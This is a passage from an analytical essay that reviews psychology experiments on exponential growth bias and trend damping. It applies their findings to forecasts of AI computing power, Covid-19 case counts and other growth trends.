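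Later experiments avoid some of these problems. The economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff measured the bias in a representative sample of US adults and paid them for accurate answers. In their 2016 paper, they estimated that about a third of the participants ignored compounding completely. People with a stronger bias had also accumulated less wealth, although this doesn't show that the bias was the cause.

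Levy and Tasoff used a different model, in which people expect a weighted average of exponential and straight-line growth:

ακ(1 + ρ)^t + (1 − α)κ(1 + ρt).

Here an α of 1 means no bias, and an α of 0 means that the person expects the same amount of growth every year. If an account pays 7% a year, $1,000 grows to about $15,000 in forty years. Someone with an α of 0 expects $3,800, and someone with an α of 0.5 expects $9,400. In an experiment described in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over forty years.

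The two models predict quite different errors over long periods. In Levy and Tasoff's model, someone with an α of 0.5 can never be wrong by more than a factor of two, because the estimate always includes half of the true growth. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's model, the error has no such limit. With a β of 0.5, an estimate is too low by a factor of 32 after ten doublings and about 1,000 after twenty.

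### Growth rates, doubling times and dates

Telling people the growth rate also avoids the guesswork in the pollution task. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, did this with 459 students at Swiss universities, none of whom studied science or mathematics. They ran the experiment in March 2020, when the pandemic had put exponential growth in the news. The students were asked about a country with 974 cases of a disease. One group learned that cases grew by 26% a day and another that they doubled every three days, which is the same rate. Both groups estimated the number of cases after thirty days. Two more groups received the same information but estimated how long it would take to reach a million cases. All four groups also answered a version with slower growth, of 9% a day or a doubling every eight days.

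| Growth | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 9% a day | Cases after 30 days | 13,000 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubles every 8 days | Cases after 30 days | 13,000 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 26% a day | Days to 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
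| Doubles every 3 days | Days to 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |
| 9% a day | Days to 1 million cases | 80 | 90 | 54% |
| Doubles every 8 days | Days to 1 million cases | 80 | 80 | 28% |

Students who knew the doubling time did much better. In the faster case, their median answer was too low by a factor of about four, compared with 67 for those who knew the daily percentage. Doubling a number a few times is fairly easy, but hardly anyone can raise 1.26 to the thirtieth power in their head. A student could have converted 26% a day into a doubling every three days and counted ten doublings, but most people don't know how to do that.

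Asking for a date instead of a number also helped, partly because an error looks smaller as a length of time, as it did with Kurzweil's supercomputer forecast. Leaving out one of the ten doublings changes the date by only three days. This can't fully explain the improvement, because the share of students who underestimated growth also fell, from 67% to 21% among those who knew the doubling time. A share near half, such as the 42% in the table, could mean that people made errors in both directions rather than that they answered accurately.

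Neither model fits all the median answers with a single parameter value. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's model, with α at 1, β would have to be 0.39 to produce the median answer for 26% a day and 0.63 for 9% a day. The doubling times give β values of 0.80 and 1.05. In Levy and Tasoff's model, α would have to be below 0.01 for 26% a day and about 0.15 for 9% a day. So it would be a mistake to use β from one of these experiments to predict how people will judge the growth of computing power. As a rough illustration, if new compute grows 2.5× per year, it increases 98-fold in five years. A person with a β of 0.39 would expect a sixfold increase, and one with a β of 0.80 would expect a 39-fold increase.

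Schonger and Sele also asked how many cases the country would avoid by slowing the growth from 26% to 9% a day. The correct answer is about 985,000, but the median answer was 8,600 among students who knew the percentages and 82,000 among those who knew the doubling times. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021), a second paper about two of the four groups, found that these errors were larger than the students' answers to the other questions would suggest. When the students instead estimated how much time the country would gain before reaching a million cases, the median answers were 60 and 50 days, respectively, and the correct answer was about 50.

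People who underestimate how much computing power grows at 5× per year will probably also underestimate how much smaller it would be if growth slowed to 2.5× per year. Asking how many years a slowdown would delay a given level of computing power seems likely to produce better answers than asking how much smaller computing power would be in a given year.

### Straight lines, difficult sums and the wrong curve

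These experiments are hard to combine into a single estimate of the bias. In a plan for a systematic review, *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022) found about a dozen studies on diseases and judged the studies' methods too different for a meta-analysis. These differences also make it hard to tell what causes the error. Researchers have suggested three main explanations.

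The most common explanation is that people project growth in a straight line, adding the same amount in every period. This fits the savings experiment and the third of Levy and Tasoff's sample who ignored compounding. It also roughly fits the answers of Schonger and Sele's students who knew the daily percentage. Straight-line growth would give about 8,600 cases after thirty days at 26% a day, and 3,600 at 9%. The median answers of 15,000 and 5,000 are higher, but in the faster case the median is much closer to the straight-line figure than to the correct one.

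The students who knew the doubling time can't have been simply adding 974 cases every three days, because that would have given fewer than 11,000 after thirty days, and their median answer was 256,000. Rounding 974 to 1,000 and doubling it eight times instead of ten gives exactly that number. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that many of them understood the growth and either lost count or gave up early.

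Difficult arithmetic is therefore a second explanation. Cordes, Foltice and Langer, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, distinguish arithmetic problems, which a calculator can solve, from conceptual ones. A spreadsheet is enough for someone who knows that growth compounds but can't do the calculation. It doesn't help someone who believes that 26% a day for thirty days means 780% in total, because they will enter the wrong formula. Most experiments can't separate the two kinds of error, because participants aren't allowed a calculator or don't have time to use one.

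Professional forecasters of computing power calculate their results, so the arithmetic part of the bias should hardly affect them. It is more likely to affect their readers, who may read that new compute doubles every nine months without working out how much growth that implies over ten years.

The third explanation is that people see the growth speeding up but mistake an exponential curve for a quadratic one. A quadratic also gets steeper, but its percentage growth shrinks each year. Over a short stretch the two can look almost the same, especially if the data are noisy. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (2022), Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. The participants extended straight lines precisely and with little bias, but they underestimated noisy exponential growth. Mistaking exponential curves for quadratic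 ones accounted for some of the errors.

Mistaking an exponential for a quadratic can produce a very large error. The quadratic that passes through 3, 20 and 148 reaches only 737 at the point where the exponential reaches 8,100. Students in the 1978 experiment who saw these three numbers typically answered about 780, close to the quadratic's value. But when Wagenaar and Timmers tested the polynomial explanation more generally, it failed for students who saw five or seven numbers. Their answers were much lower than the polynomials predicted.

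None of the three explanations accounts for all the results. People seem to use whatever method the task makes easy, such as adding percentages, counting doublings or following the bend in a curve. All three methods tend to underestimate exponential growth, which would explain why the error is common even though its size varies widely.

People also differ a great deal in how well they judge exponential change. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) found that people judged falling series much better than rising ones, and that about a quarter of participants met the statistical standard on falling series. Timmers and Wagenaar thought that rising series are so difficult that almost everyone does badly, which hides the differences between people.

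A falling series leaves less room for error because a quantity near zero can't fall much further. Anyone who extends the series in a straight line also soon gets a negative number and notices the mistake. Analysts can present progress in computing as a rising or a falling series, since performance per dollar doubles whenever the cost of a calculation halves. Readers may find the falling cost easier to extrapolate, although nobody in these experiments judged computing costs.

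### Do logarithmic graphs help?

Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and people are good at extending straight lines, so a logarithmic graph should reduce the bias. Ciccione and colleagues found that it did, and that mathematical knowledge also helped.

Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found a more limited benefit. They recruited 122 volunteers, aged 18 to 74, through social media in April 2020 and explained logarithmic scales to them. The volunteers saw graphs of five imaginary epidemics over twenty days and estimated the number of cases on day thirty, which ranged from 2,000 to 10,000. Each epidemic appeared on both an ordinary scale and a logarithmic one. The vertical axis ended either at 1,000, which suited the data, or at 10,000, as it might if the graph also showed a country with a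 more advanced outbreak.

For the slowest epidemic, which grew by an average of 31% a day, estimates from the logarithmic graphs were close to the correct number. At 34%, they were also better than estimates from the ordinary graphs. At 36% to 38%, people underestimated growth on both scales. The worst estimates came from ordinary graphs whose axis ended at 10,000, because the early growth looked almost flat. The range of the axis made no difference to estimates from the logarithmic graphs.

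The accurate result at 31% may be partly luck. Hutzler and colleagues made growth slow during each epidemic, as it did in the real one, so the lines on the logarithmic graphs were not quite straight. For the slowest epidemic, daily growth fell to 22% by the end. Extending the latest part of the line with a ruler would have given too high a number. If people extended the line too steeply but read the scale too low, the two errors would roughly cancel. That would also fit the underestimates at higher growth rates, where reading the scale correctly matters more.

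Hutzler and colleagues also removed 27 answers above 50,000 and another 22 that were far above the average for their condition. This is a reasonable way to deal with typing errors, and it affected only 2% of the answers. But they analyzed averages, which a few very high answers can change a lot. Keeping just the 27 answers would have raised the overall average by more than 500 cases, when the average correct answer was 6,000. People can overestimate exponential growth by an enormous amount, so the median is usually safer than the average.

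Other evidence is less favourable to graphs. In the 1978 paper, people extrapolated more accurately from tables of numbers than from graphs. A simple graphical aid did not reduce the bias in Levy and Tasoff's survey. Hutzler and colleagues acknowledged that researchers studying interest rates had not considered logarithmic graphs useful for accurate estimates, but argued that early in an epidemic, noticing exponential growth at all is more important than getting the final number right.

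Much of this conflict may arise because the experiments gave people different tasks. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people made more mistakes with logarithmic graphs when describing what a graph showed, and more mistakes with ordinary graphs when predicting how the growth would continue. A short lesson reduced both kinds of mistake and helped people with more mathematical education the most.

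Logarithmic graphs of computing power should therefore help readers see where growth is heading, but readers may misread the scale, so authors should also print the numbers.

### Warnings, explanations and smaller steps

Knowing about the bias doesn't protect people from it. Schonger and Sele asked their students how most other participants had answered the question about the fast-growing disease. Among those who knew the daily percentage, 83% thought most others had answered too low, yet 90% of the group had answered too low themselves. Among those who knew the doubling time, 91% thought the others had underestimated the growth.

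In another experiment, Levy and Tasoff found that people were overconfident about their ability to answer questions on exponential growth, even with a spreadsheet. Overconfident people see little reason to look for help, so the bias can persist even when the tools to correct it are free.

Wagenaar and Sagaria found that explaining exponential growth didn't improve people's forecasts. Schonger and Sele reviewed later work and reported that teaching sometimes reduces the bias a little and sometimes has almost no effect.

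A short correction worked better in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020). Lammers and his colleagues ran three online experiments with Americans in March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases in the US on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 46% on average. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. Because these guesses were about the recent past, they depended on what people had heard in the news as well as on how they thought about growth.

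In the second experiment, half of the participants first read three sentences saying that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their answers curved upward more, as exponential growth does, and they supported social distancing more strongly than the other half did. But the other half wasn't told the doubling time, so the improvement could have come from knowing it rather than from the warning about steady growth. The doubling time seems the more likely cause, given how little awareness helped the Swiss students.

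The third experiment was a fairer test because everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time. Half of the participants directly estimated the number of cases fifteen days later. The others first estimated the number after three, six, nine and twelve days, and their final estimates were 173% higher than those of the first group. Support for social distancing was again higher among those who estimated in steps, and a statistical analysis linked this to their higher estimates.

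This appears to contradict earlier work. Wagenaar and Timmers reported that forecasting one year at a time didn't change β, because people applied the same multiplier at every step and it was too small. Lammers and colleagues probably got a different result because they gave participants the right multiplier and made each step one doubling time long. Participants then only had to double five times to reach the correct factor of 32. Smaller steps help only people who know the growth factor.

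The same method works for computing power. Someone who knows that new compute doubles every nine months can write down 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 64 for the next four and a half years. This takes less than a minute and requires no understanding of exponents. The accountant in Alexandria used the same method to convince Ibn Khallikan.

Experience with exponential growth may help people learn to judge it. Lammers and colleagues cited a study which found that living through very high inflation in the early 1980s could make Israelis more receptive to explanations of exponential growth. They suggested that the pandemic had a similar effect, and that earlier attempts to correct the bias had failed because the examples didn't matter to people. However, other studies have found the bias in people with relevant experience or advanced mathematical training, so neither reliably removes it.

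### Experiments with a fixed growth rate

Nearly all of these experiments give participants a growth rate, or let them infer one, and count continued growth at that rate as the correct answer. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that the process "goes on uninhibited". Schonger and Sele gave a single growth rate for the whole thirty days. Such experiments test whether people can work out the consequences of a growth rate, but not whether they can judge how long it will last.

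Participants don't always accept the experimenter's assumptions. A student told that cases of a disease grow by 26% a day may expect people to start staying at home and so give a lower number, even though the question doesn't mention this. Schonger and Sele noted that exponential models often suit only a limited period, because capacity is finite, and that a logistic model may be better in the long run. An answer of 15,000 cases could therefore come from someone who multiplied badly or from someone who expected the growth to slow.

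Doubts about continued growth can't explain most of the bias in that experiment, because the bias depended on the wording. Students told the percentage had the same reasons to expect a slowdown as those told the doubling time, but their median answer was seventeen times lower. Some of the remaining error, a factor of about four, may still have come from such doubts.

Hutzler and colleagues came closest to a realistic test, because the growth in their graphs slowed over time and participants had to continue it by eye. But they compared each estimate only with the simulated number of cases, and didn't ask what growth rate the person expected. Asking participants for both could separate errors in the expected growth rate from errors in working out the total. If someone expects growth to fall from 2.5× to 1.5× per year and works out the total correctly, their low forecast comes from a judgement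 about future growth that may turn out to be right.

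## Whether doubting a growth trend is a mistake

People who doubt that computing power will keep growing at its recent rate often hear that they are mistaking exponential growth for linear growth. The experiments make this explanation plausible, but the doubters may also have good reasons to expect a slowdown.

### The case against the doubters

Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) called the mistake the "intuitive linear" view. Any short stretch of an exponential curve looks almost straight, and recent experience dominates people's memories, so they assume progress will continue at its current pace. Kurzweil thought sophisticated commentators did this too. A Nobel laureate had told him that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed it would take a hundred years at the pace of 2001, but he believed the pace was doubling every decade, so he expected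 it in 25.

Kurzweil's sum seems to be slightly off. If the pace starts at 1 and doubles smoothly every ten years, the progress made in T years is (10/ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1), which reaches 100 after 30 years. Applying each decade's final pace to the whole decade gives his figure of 25 years (10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100). The same shortcut gives his figure of about 20,000 years of progress for the twenty-first century, while smooth doubling gives about 14,800. He believed that the doubling time was shrinking as well, which would bring the dates forward, but the shortcut matches both of his numbers. The error doesn't affect his main point because it is small compared with the gap between 30 years and 100.

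Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (2026) that people evolved to expect linear growth, such as covering twice the distance by walking for twice as long, and that this intuition fails badly for AI. He wrote that the largest training runs had grown from about 10^14 FLOP in 2010 to over 10^26, a trillionfold increase. That is forty doublings, or about 5.5× per year. Growth since AlexNet in 2012 is only about 4× per year, so his figure depends heavily on the tiny models at the beginning.

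In early 2020, many politicians and journalists treated Covid-19 as a remote problem long after the growth in cases pointed to a pandemic. In *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025), Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, thought people were doing the same with AI by looking at the mistakes of current models and ignoring how fast the models were improving.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) calls this "exponential blindness". Its example is Ge and colleagues' logistic curve for task length. On the day their paper appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the exponential trend.

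There is a good case that doubting a growth trend is a mistake. Most people misjudge exponential growth, and engineers have repeatedly predicted limits on chip improvement that came later than expected or not at all. Someone who feels that growth can't continue, but can't say what will stop it, has good reason to distrust the feeling.

### How different errors produce the same forecast

People who make low forecasts aren't necessarily assuming linear growth. New compute has been growing 2.5× per year. The table compares five more years at that rate with a linear forecast, which adds the same amount every year.

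| Year | Growth of 2.5× per year | Same amount added each year | Yearly growth in the straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5× |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4 | 1.6× |
| 3 | 16 | 5.5 | 1.4× |
| 4 | 39 | 7 | 1.3× |
| 5 | 98 | 8.5 | 1.2× |

Suppose Alice believes growth will stay at 2.5× but adds 1.5 each year because she doesn't understand compounding. Bob expects growth to slow as money and electricity run short, so he multiplies by the factors in the last column. Both forecast 8.5, but Alice's forecast is wrong even if she is right about the growth rate, while Bob's is wrong only if growth doesn't slow as he expects.

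We can therefore infer little from a low forecast about how someone reached it. If people like Alice and people like Bob are equally likely to doubt a trend, knowing that someone doubts it doesn't help us tell which kind of person they are.

Many published doubters are clearly like Bob. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, and nobody who thought growth was a straight line would do that. In *Conflating Convenience with Correctness*, a sceptic of epidemic models accepted that early Covid-19 cases fitted an exponential, but pointed out that website visits had too during the internet bubble of 1999. The sceptic objected to assuming that the growth rate would stay the same.

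A forum post called *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* shows how a person can understand exponentials and still be wrong. Its author, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, compared AI to bacteria that multiply until they reach the side of the dish. The post predicted that computing power would soon hold AI back because Moore's law was slowing. Developers instead bought far more chips, so training compute kept growing quickly. The mistake was about what drives the growth, not about arithmetic. One reader disagreed with the post only about where the curve would level off, expecting this to happen far above human ability.

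The post also argued that predicting exponential growth means predicting that there will be no constraints. That is true only of growth that lasts forever. A forecast for 2030 requires only that constraints don't slow growth before then.

Someone who extrapolates the trend can reply that the reason for a low forecast doesn't matter in practice. An electricity company that plans for 8.5 times as much computing and gets 98 times as much will have built too little, whether it reasoned like Alice or like Bob. People may also cite limits to growth mainly to justify a number they chose because the larger one sounded absurd.

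This is a fair point about the harm the error does, but it assumes that growth continues. Anyone who doubted Intel's 2001 forecast of 20-gigahertz processors was right, and correcting for exponential growth bias would have made their own forecast worse. The remedies also differ, since Alice needs a calculator and Bob needs evidence about chip factories, power and budgets.

Showing people the correct total can reveal which error they are making. Alice should change her forecast when she sees the 98, and Bob shouldn't. Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, recommends writing predictions down and comparing them with what happened. This would work best if people also recorded the growth rate they expected.

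### Why people expect trends to weaken

Psychologists have found that people forecast below rising trends and above falling ones, a pattern they call trend damping. *Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) tested three explanations for it.

1. People start from the latest value and don't adjust far enough for the trend. This would make damping a plain error.
2. People drift towards the average of the trends they have seen in the experiment. Damping would then be an artefact of showing them a mixture of rising and falling series.
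3. People have learned that growth usually levels off, and allow for it. Damping would then be an adaptation to the world outside the laboratory.

In the first experiment, participants saw graphs of a company's sales over fifty periods and clicked to forecast the next eight. Sales followed 50 + 300 × (x/50)^k, plus noise, where x is the period. Growth speeds up if k is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Harvey and Reimers analysed the forecasts of 662 people. People damped most of the steeper curves, but they forecast values above the trend for curves that were slowing down, which Harvey and Reimers call anti-damping. This result counts against the first explanation, because someone who adjusts too little for a trend should never overshoot it.

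People also forecast higher values for the two curves everyone saw (k = 1.5 and k = 2) if the other curves in their set were steep. A second experiment used straight lines and 299 paid participants, who could earn bonuses for accuracy. They forecast too much growth for shallow lines and too little for steep ones, and the other lines in their set again affected their forecasts.

The results so far fitted both remaining explanations. In the third experiment, Harvey and Reimers therefore showed each person only one series, so that forecasts could not drift towards the trends in other series. In the 965 people's forecasts they analysed, damping still appeared for straight and accelerating series, and anti-damping for slowing ones. They concluded that people compare what they see with the growth they are used to.

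Harvey and Reimers found that people forecast too little growth for straight series, which they would have forecast correctly by simply extending the lines. Ciccione and colleagues found that people extended straight lines with little bias. The results may differ because Harvey and Reimers described a company's profits or losses, which people have reasons to expect to change. Forecasts were higher for profits than for losses, so the labels did affect the answers.

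The evidence for adaptation is indirect. Harvey and Reimers inferred it by ruling out the alternatives and didn't measure what growth their participants were used to. They cite an older study by Gideon Keren, in which Israelis damped rising food prices much less than Canadians did, presumably because Israel had much higher inflation. This result is consistent with adaptation, though the two countries also differ in other ways. Not all psychologists have accepted the conclusion. In *Adaptive Anchoring Model*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2017) still modelled damping as too small an adjustment from recent values.

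The experiments also involved little growth. Even the steepest curve rose by only about a third over the eight periods, while new compute would grow 98-fold in five years at its recent rate. A habit of lowering forecasts could explain an answer that is 10% too low, but not the results of the pollution experiment, in which most people gave less than a tenth of the correct value. Some damping is sensible, as its record in statistical forecasting shows, but people who damp by a factor of ten or more are probably also miscalculating.

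### What Covid-19 cases did in March 2020

Schrittwieser's comparison with the pandemic is a good one to test because straight-line and exponential forecasts of US cases both failed within weeks. Fansher, Adkins and colleagues (2022) note in *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?* that the US had 75 confirmed cases on 1 March 2020 and 7,038 on 18 March, and ask how many there would be by 8 April.

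A straight line through the two figures gives about 15,600 cases on 8 April. Doubling every 2.6 days, the rate the figures imply, gives 1.9 million. The official count that day was about 400,000, so the straight line was too low by a factor of about 26 and the exponential was too high by a factor of nearly five.

Someone who had to choose between the two should have chosen the exponential, so Schrittwieser is right about the people who dismissed the early growth. But a forecaster who expected the growth rate to fall could have beaten both. There were good reasons to expect this, since people were starting to stay at home and some of the early growth came from more testing.

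### The 2022 forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks with 80 superforecasters, who had done very well in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. It gives no medians for computing power, hardware prices or spending on AI, but its results for AI benchmarks and climate technology help to test the straight-line explanation.

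| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability given to the AI results that occurred | 9.7% | 24.6% | – |
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable power, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| CO₂ captured directly from air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The first row covers three benchmarks and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress but overestimated the climate technologies, by a factor of 32 or more for carbon capture. A general habit of thinking in straight lines can't explain errors in opposite directions. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in all three rows, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

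The reasons the forecasters gave don't look like straight-line thinking either, since both sides were discussing whether a trend would last. According to Hadshar, who worked with the institute to summarise their arguments, those who doubted that advanced AI would come soon said that scaling laws, the regular improvements in AI models that come with more computing power and data, might not hold. They also pointed to the poor record of past forecasts about AI. Others replied that scaling laws might well hold and that recent progress had been faster than predicted.

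The tournament gives extrapolators some support. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend, and there was no evidence that the median forecast beat it either. But individual forecasters also failed to beat a program that predicted no change. The institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, so the results are weak evidence about quantities that double every few months.

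People who forecast computing power directly have also both underestimated and overestimated its growth. Lohn and Musser expected too little growth in training compute, while OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling and Intel's clock speeds implied far too much. If exponential growth bias were the main problem among professionals, most of their errors should have been underestimates.

### Treating a fitted rate as a law

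The opposite mistake is to measure a growth rate over a few years and then treat it as a property of the technology. In the late 1990s, people in the telecoms industry often said that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. It had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, but in 1998 the AT&T researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling only about once a year. Over three years, traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 2,000-fold, while traffic that doubles every year grows eightfold. Companies laid far more cable than anyone would need for years.

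In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) come close to making this mistake while warning about it. They write that exponential growth is "ultimately unsustainable" and that people tend to expect straight lines. They then assume that the seven-month doubling METR found for 2019–2025 will continue to 2030, and predict AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4" and 200 times more capable than GPT-5.

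This is consistent, because a trend can last until 2030 and end later. But they give no reason to think that the limits lie beyond 2030, and the forecast is very sensitive to the rate. The Foundation for American Innovation gives the doubling time as five to seven months. At five months, the forecast of 200 becomes about 1,700. If growth in computing power halved after GPT-5, and progress slowed in proportion as Whitfill and his co-authors assume, the forecast would be 14.

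"Capable" is also a loose word for METR's measure of task length. A task 5,000 times as long as a one-minute task takes about 83 hours, or two working weeks. An AI that can do two weeks' work is a big advance on one that can do a minute's, but "5000 times" isn't obviously the right description of the difference. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

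*Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) treats the same trend more carefully by discussing what could change it. One possibility is that AI systems will need to run scientific experiments to keep improving, which would slow their progress. According to the post, there was no sign of this by November 2025, and the trend had if anything become steeper. Readers can check a doubt like this against later data.

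A commenter on *All exponentials are eventually s curves* made a similar case for S-curves. An exponential forecast will eventually fail, but we can't tell from it when. An S-curve forecast will probably be wrong too, but it includes a ceiling and a date, so people can find out where it went wrong. Ge and colleagues' curve failed almost immediately, so readers learned something from it quickly.

Graphs may encourage overconfidence in a trend. Fansher and colleagues found that people who saw Covid-19 cases in a line graph made less accurate forecasts than people who saw the same numbers in a table, but felt more confident.

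### Bartlett and the lily pond

O'Neill and colleagues quote the physicist Albert Bartlett, who said that humanity's greatest shortcoming is "our inability to understand the exponential function". The line often appears in arguments that AI will advance faster than people expect, but Bartlett was arguing that growth in population and energy use has to stop, and that people would notice the limits too late. It comes from his lecture *Arithmetic, Population, and Energy*, which he gave 1,792 times, according to *Is This the Greatest Shortcoming of the Human Race?* (Mauldin, 2023).

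*The Limits to Growth* used a French riddle to make the same argument. A water lily doubles in size every day and will cover a pond in thirty days. If the owner waits to cut it back until it covers half the pond, that will be on the twenty-ninth day, with one day left to act. On the twenty-fifth day the lily covers only 3% of the pond, so the owner could easily think there is plenty of room.

In Bartlett's version, bacteria double every minute and fill a bottle at noon. Just in time, they find three more bottles, which gives them four times the space. They fill all four by two minutes past twelve.

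If spending on AI computing kept growing 70% a year while world output stayed the same, it would equal all of world output in about nine years. Sixteen months before that, it would still be less than half of world output.

Alice would get the riddle wrong by underestimating the lily's growth, and so would an extrapolator who forgot about the edge of the pond. The riddle assumes that the lily grows at a fixed rate until the last day, but in practice growth often slows well before a limit, as shortages raise prices and people look for alternatives. Resilience's *We're Dumb about Exponential Growth. That's Proving Lethal* (2020) describes exponential growth as doing its damage "gradually, and then suddenly", but limits on growth don't have to arrive that way. Clock speeds stopped rising within a few years, while the doubling time for components on a chip only lengthened from one year to two.
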